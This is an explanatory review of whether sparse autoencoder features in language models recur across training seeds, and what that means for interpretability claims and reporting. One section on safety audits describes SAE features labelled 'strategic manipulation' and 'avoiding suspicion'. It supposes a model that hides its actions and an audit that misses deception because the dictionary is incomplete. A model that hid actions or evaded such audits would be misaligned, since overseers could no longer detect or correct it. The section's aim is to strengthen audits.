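Researchers can easily make features recur without learning anything about the model. For example, they could draw 16,384 random vectors, use them as the decoder of every SAE and train only the encoders. Every feature would recur with a cosine similarity of 1, although the vectors would contain no information about the model. The methods above are much less extreme, but each restricts the possible dictionaries or selects among them, so runs may produce similar features because they share the same restriction or selection rule.

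Ordinary SAEs can also share errors. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, TopK runs resembled each other (0.57) more than they resembled the true dictionary (0.48). This could happen, for example, if two concepts nearly always occur together, so that every run merges them into one feature. Song and colleagues' wide SAEs, by contrast, resembled the true features more than they resembled each other. Higher agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that their features are more accurate.

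With synthetic data, researchers can measure both how well runs agree and how close they come to the true features. If a new method improves both, as ordered SAEs did in the first synthetic test, it has done more than impose a common bias. If only agreement rises, the method has probably made the runs share more of their errors.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can also test a method on a copy of the model with random weights. Ordinary TopK SAEs lost most of their stable features on such a copy of GPT-2. If a new method produced as much agreement between seeds on the random copy as on the trained model, that agreement would not be evidence of anything the model had learned. It could come from the method, or from structure in the text that a random network preserves.

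Researchers could also compare methods with different restrictions. A feature that appears in aligned, ordered and archetypal SAEs, all trained from independent initializations, is less likely to be a product of any one restriction. The methods could still share a bias, since every SAE describes activations as sparse sums of fixed directions. Ablating a recurring feature in each SAE can show whether its effect on the model also recurs.

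A method can also raise the average reappearance rate by leaving out concepts that are hard to recover. In Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic data, the features learned for concepts that shared a plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. A cut-off of 0.3, as in the pooling example, would remove a typical one of these features, even though the concepts are real. A feature for a rare concept may be missing from all the source runs, or appear in just one and rank near the bottom of the pool.

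Such a loss would barely change the average reconstruction error, but a test on texts chosen to contain rare concepts could detect it. If a small group of features in the source SAEs detects a concept well but no equally small group in the pooled SAE does, the selection has discarded useful information. Publishing the rejected features with their reappearance rates would let other researchers check for this.

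## Can findings about features accumulate across studies?

Suppose two research groups study the same layer of the same language model. Each trains an SAE with a different seed and publishes a list of labelled features. A third researcher wants to merge the two lists into a fuller account of what the model represents.

If two groups study the same SAE, a researcher can merge their lists of findings by feature number. If the groups use separate SAEs, the researcher has to match the features first, which requires the weights of both. Closely matched features can share an entry in the merged list, but a result about what one of them does, such as an ablation effect, applies only to the SAE it was tested in until someone repeats the test in the other.

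Unmatched features are harder to merge. Listing them all as separate entries assumes that each SAE found concepts the others missed, but some of them may divide up the same information differently. About 35% of the features in each of Paulo and Belrose's nine runs had no counterpart in any other run, so a merged list would include more than 100,000 features that each appeared in only one run, about three times as many features as a single dictionary contains. A reader couldn't tell how many of them represent different concepts.

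Two groups' feature lists can differ without contradicting each other. If group A's list includes a feature for Supreme Court citations and group B's doesn't, both can be accurate, because each describes a single dictionary. The groups disagree only if A concludes that the model represents such citations and B concludes that it doesn't, and they can settle that by testing the model itself. If two closely matched features have different labels, such as "dollar sign" and "currency symbols", the groups can run both features on the same texts to see which label fits.

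Researchers can't compare some feature lists. If a group publishes labels without weights, nobody can tell whether two similar labels belong to similar vectors. Researchers also can't match vectors if one group rescaled the activations before training and didn't publish the scaling.

### What kind of unit is a feature?

Whether merging the lists makes sense depends on what features are. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose point out that this assumes there is a single correct way to divide a network into features and that SAEs can find it. Because their runs disagreed, they regard an SAE as one of several useful ways to divide up activation space. On this view, two dictionaries are like maps of a country's postal districts and its river basins. Each map is useful for some purposes, but adding the districts to the basins doesn't give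 a better count of the country's parts.

On GPT-2, about half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of training runs, which is hard to explain if the divisions between features are arbitrary. Findings about those features are more likely to accumulate across studies than findings about the rest.

Even a feature that appears under every seed may not be a basic unit of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error adds information that SAE lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information it already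 represented. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features into these groups using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, which had 768 features. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher where this feature was active than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

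Leask and colleagues also found features in larger SAEs that each resembled several features of a smaller one. They explain this with an example in which a small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Sparsity favours the combinations. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular vectors of length one, describing a blue square with both takes two features and a total activation of 2. A single "blue square" feature reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, but it adds no new information.

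To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the SAE with 49,152 features. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and described each decoder vector with about four of them. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other themes. In a test, a language model given the labels of the parts picked the original feature's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

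The case against completeness is stronger than the case against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the Einstein vector may contain information that the listed parts leave out. A vector can also be close to a sum of others even if the model uses it as a single unit, for example to recall facts about Einstein. The experiments also didn't include the very wide SAEs in which, according to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, general features should reappear. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a width to suit the task.

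These experiments varied the width, and the features may have been quite stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite the paper as one of those in which more than 90% of features in ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 reappeared in another run. Two groups could therefore publish different lists of features because they chose different widths, even if every feature survived retraining.

Song and colleagues set a more modest goal, which is for two dictionaries of the same type and width to differ only in the order and scale of their vectors. Two groups using the same training settings could meet this standard even if different settings would produce other features. Song and colleagues argue that training choices can bring real SAEs close to it, and that researchers should therefore report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. With their average similarity of about 0.8, many features could still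 fail to reappear, but the case for reporting consistency holds whether it is high or low.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest a different unit, the subspace that a group of unstable features shares. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular vectors of length one that span a subspace. Removing that subspace from an activation vector $h$ leaves $h-QQ^{\mathsf T}h$. If another run spans the same subspace with rotated vectors $QR$, then

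$$(QR)(QR)^{\mathsf T}=QRR^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}=QQ^{\mathsf T}.$$

Both groups therefore remove exactly the same information, even if none of their features match. Results from such an experiment could accumulate across runs.

Subspaces small enough to interpret are hard to find. Removing the roughly 500 dimensions that the unstable features spanned on GPT-2 would destroy most of the activation. A smaller subspace could still contain several concepts, so an ablation wouldn't show which of them mattered. Gerasimov and colleagues leave recovering individual features within these subspaces to future work.

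### Sharing one public dictionary

Groups can avoid having to match features across SAEs by using the same public SAE. For models with more than 10 billion parameters, Barez and colleagues name Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, which cover the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, as the main open collections. Llama Scope offers SAEs for a smaller Llama model. In a shared dictionary, a feature number refers to the same unit for every group, so one group can label a feature, another can ablate it, and a third can find texts where the label fails.

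Results from studies that use the same SAE add up to knowledge of that SAE's dictionary. If training merged two concepts into one feature, or produced no feature for some concept, the same flaw affects every study that uses the dictionary. Ten studies of one feature can establish very well what it responds to, but they are not ten independent confirmations that the model treats the concept as a unit. A second SAE from the same collection may not be fully independent either. All the Gemma Scope SAEs, for example, started from the same seed.

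Researchers who share a dictionary need to share its weights, because the training code and seed may not reproduce them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an audit of two small SAEs with 128 features each. Retraining the original configuration with fixed seeds, but on one processor thread instead of several, produced different weights. The number of features with each property changed, although the main qualitative finding held.

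The team that trains a shared SAE is in the best position to check it. It could train several more with different seeds and publish each feature's reappearance rate next to its label. The extra training would be expensive, but it would only have to be done once, and everyone who used the dictionary would benefit. Song and colleagues recommend reporting their average similarity score for shared SAEs, but someone who relies on one feature would need that feature's own rate. When the team releases a new version of the dictionary, it could also publish a table matching old feature numbers to new ones, so that earlier findings remain usable.

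### Studies that retrained their own SAEs

A few applied studies have measured how much their features depend on the seed. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to categorize the reasoning steps of nine language models trained to reason at length before answering. For each model, they averaged the activations within each sentence of its reasoning and trained a very small TopK SAE on the averages. The SAEs they selected had 5 to 15 features.

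Venhoff and colleagues tested seed dependence on one of these SAEs, a 15-feature SAE from layer 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it five times and matched the features of every pair of runs one-to-one. On average, 93.3% of the features, or 14 out of 15, had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean similarity was 0.886. They conclude that the categories come mainly from the geometry of the activations rather than the seed.

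For that SAE, the conclusion is reasonable. With so few features, it can represent only the largest differences between sentences, which are likely to be the same in every run. But the cosine of 0.886 would be more convincing alongside the average cosine between different features of one run, because even different features could have a high cosine if the activations lie far from zero. The test also doesn't cover the other eight models, or show whether an SAE with 10 features would give a coarser version of the same categories or different ones.

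Venhoff and colleagues' main result depends only partly on the SAE's decoder vectors. They trained a new steering vector for each category in the base model, which is the model before reasoning training. These vectors closed about 76% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, and 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's reasoning. But the SAE still determined the categories and when each vector was applied. Repeating the whole procedure with each of the five retrained SAEs would show how much the 76% depends on the seed.

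*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) found far less agreement. It studied small networks that learn to solve equations from physics, such as the heat equation. For each of six equations, the researchers trained three networks, and for each network they trained three SAEs with 512 features each. The mean matched cosine between SAEs was 0.33 to 0.37, depending on the equation, and only 1% to 2% of features had a cosine above 0.7.

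Patil and colleagues take the low agreement between seeds to mean that different seeds find different but equally valid descriptions. However, random vectors would score almost as well. With 512 candidates in 128 dimensions, the best match for a random vector has a cosine of about 0.3. A unique solution would also need the spark condition, which can hold in 128 dimensions only with 64 or fewer active features, and the SAEs averaged 77 to 141. The low agreement may therefore result from SAEs that aren't sparse enough, and it is weak evidence about whether the networks have reproducible features.

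To test their causal claim, Patil and colleagues chose the feature whose activation most closely followed each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the temperature curve. They then ablated that feature and measured how concentrated the effect was in space and time. They report that this concentration varied little between seeds for four of the six equations. But those seeds were for the networks under study rather than the SAEs, and the features came from only one SAE per network. The comparison with control features is also unclear, because they define a negative difference as favouring the chosen feature but count positive differences as successes. The difference was positive for four of the six equations.

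Patil and colleagues can claim that, in each network, one SAE contains features that track physical quantities. The strongest correlation for each equation was between 0.69 and 0.95. They could extend the claim by choosing the best feature for each quantity in the other two SAEs they already have for each network, then repeating the ablation. If the correlations and effects were similar, the finding would hold across seeds even though the vectors don't match.

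*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that 21% of features were reproducible across three seeds in SAEs for a small model of clinical data. The paper therefore treats individual features as statistical properties of the model's representation, not as robust biomarkers. Its broader results on predicting patient deaths appeared stable, but it doesn't measure how much they varied between seeds.

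The paper suggests that the model's small size made its features less reproducible, while Venhoff and colleagues cite small size as a reason for good agreement. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller models, which supports Venhoff and colleagues' view. The 21% may also come from a stricter measure than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, if it counts only features that all three runs shared.

### What a safety audit can take from one SAE

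Some AI developers now use SAE features in safety assessments. Anthropic lists them among the practical tools it tried in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the model's capabilities and safety tests, including a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that card, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find features that influenced its behaviour. The features' labels included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

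The summary describes only one SAE, so it can't show that the same features would appear after retraining with a new seed. A reader should check whether the card reports the result from a second SAE before treating one of these features as a unit of the model.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor concludes. If the feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" is active while the model hides an action, and ablating it makes the model stop hiding them, the auditor has learned something about the model. The experiment changed the model's own activations, so a second SAE without that feature wouldn't invalidate the result. The auditor still has to show that the label describes the effect. But if the auditor finds no active feature with a worrying label and concludes that the model isn't deceiving anyone, that conclusion depends on the dictionary being complete.

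### Matching claims to evidence

For each of six kinds of claim, the table lists the evidence needed and a check that doesn't depend on which features a particular run found. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a chosen concept from a model's activations.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Check that doesn't depend on feature identity |
|---|---|---|
| This feature of this SAE responds to X | The label predicts activation on new texts, using the same weights | Score the feature on texts with and without X that people collected independently |
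| The model represents X | Activations reveal X better than those of a copy with random weights | Train a probe for X on both models |
| X has a causal role | Changing X changes the predicted output and leaves unrelated outputs alone | Edit activations along a probe's direction, or swap them between prompts with and without X |
| A circuit produces the behaviour | The same groups have similar influence across runs and prompt samples | Intervene on the model's own attention heads and MLPs |
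| The list of features is complete | New runs and wider SAEs add no information | Choose a set of concepts in advance and count how many the list covers |
| The model doesn't represent X | Repeated searches fail on texts chosen to contain X | Train probes at several layers and test the model's behaviour |

An experiment on a model that designs molecules illustrates the checks for representation and causal role. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) tested whether the model represents how many more bonds each atom can form. They trained a probe at each of the model's six layers, and the best one predicted the number with 99% accuracy. Adding multiples of the probe's direction to the activations made single bonds less likely and double and triple bonds more likely, but it seldom changed the model's choice of bond.

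This experiment doesn't use an SAE, so another group could repeat it on the same model and compare the results directly. Varadi and colleagues also trained SAEs, and found that early-layer features in a smaller SAE had close matches in a larger one, with an average cosine similarity above 0.92. That comparison tests the effect of width, not seed, so there is stronger evidence that the valence result would survive a change of seed than that the labels of individual features would.

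Barez and colleagues recommend considering supervised methods such as probes when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. SAEs are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to test. A group could use its own SAE to find a candidate concept, then publish a probe and a set of test texts that others can use without matching features between SAEs. However, a probe can detect information that the model never uses, or something that merely tends to occur with the concept. A failed probe doesn't prove that the concept is absent, because the model could represent it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

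Barez and colleagues suggest testing three properties when a study makes a causal claim about a feature. A feature labelled "French text" is necessary if ablating it stops the model from writing French, sufficient if activating it alone makes the model write French, and specific if intervening on it doesn't also change other behaviour, such as how the model writes German. A feature can fail the necessity test and still represent French, because the model may have other ways to produce the same output. Running the tests on the corresponding feature or group of features in a new run would show whether the causal role survives retraining.

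Leask and colleagues' method can test completeness across seeds. A researcher could add the unmatched features of run B to run A, even if both have the same width. If the reconstruction error falls, run B's features contain information that run A's lack. Adding features also increases the number active at once, which can lower the error by itself, so a fair comparison would allow run A the same number of active features. Passing this test in a few runs wouldn't prove that the list is complete, since every SAE might miss the same rare concept.

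Feature consistency alone doesn't support claims about what the model does. Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still lead to plausible explanations that misdescribe how the model works. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the audit of small SAEs described above, found features whose decoder vectors matched a known direction to three decimal places. Some of these never activated in 500 samples that contained what the direction represented. A comparison of decoder vectors could count such a feature as a perfect match in every run, even though ablating it would have had no effect on those samples. The audit also found that cosine similarity was a reasonable guide to causal quality in a good SAE but close to uninformative in a poor one.

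### What to report

A study that publishes SAE features should also publish the SAE's weights, the exact layer and position in the model, any scaling of the activations, and the training settings, so that others can match its features to those from other SAEs. If the study compares runs, it should also report whether the runs shared initial weights or data order, the matching rule and threshold, how many features passed, and the average cosine similarity.

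Li recommends that studies relying on ablation report how many matched feature pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, as well as how many have similar vectors. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting the percentage of dead features and the rate of duplicates, since both can distort a comparison between runs.

Readers also need to know the number of runs, because a few runs can't show that a feature is stable. If a feature returns in one additional run, its true reappearance rate could still be as low as 5%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. If it returns in all of four additional runs, the number in Venhoff and colleagues' comparison, the lower bound rises to 47%. If it returns in all of nine, the bound rises to 72%.

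Seed variation also affects comparisons between types of SAE. Suppose one type scores 0.73 on a benchmark and another scores 0.71, but retraining either with a new seed changes its score by 0.03. The ranking could then reverse. Barez and colleagues note that few published comparisons have rigorously accounted for this variation.

Song and colleagues recommend retraining the SAE when researchers develop new types of SAE, run benchmarks or release a dictionary for others to use, but they don't ask it of every study. A team with a small budget and a single practical question may do better to spend the money on longer training or a wider search for good settings. Song and colleagues say such a team should report as a limitation that it didn't check consistency.
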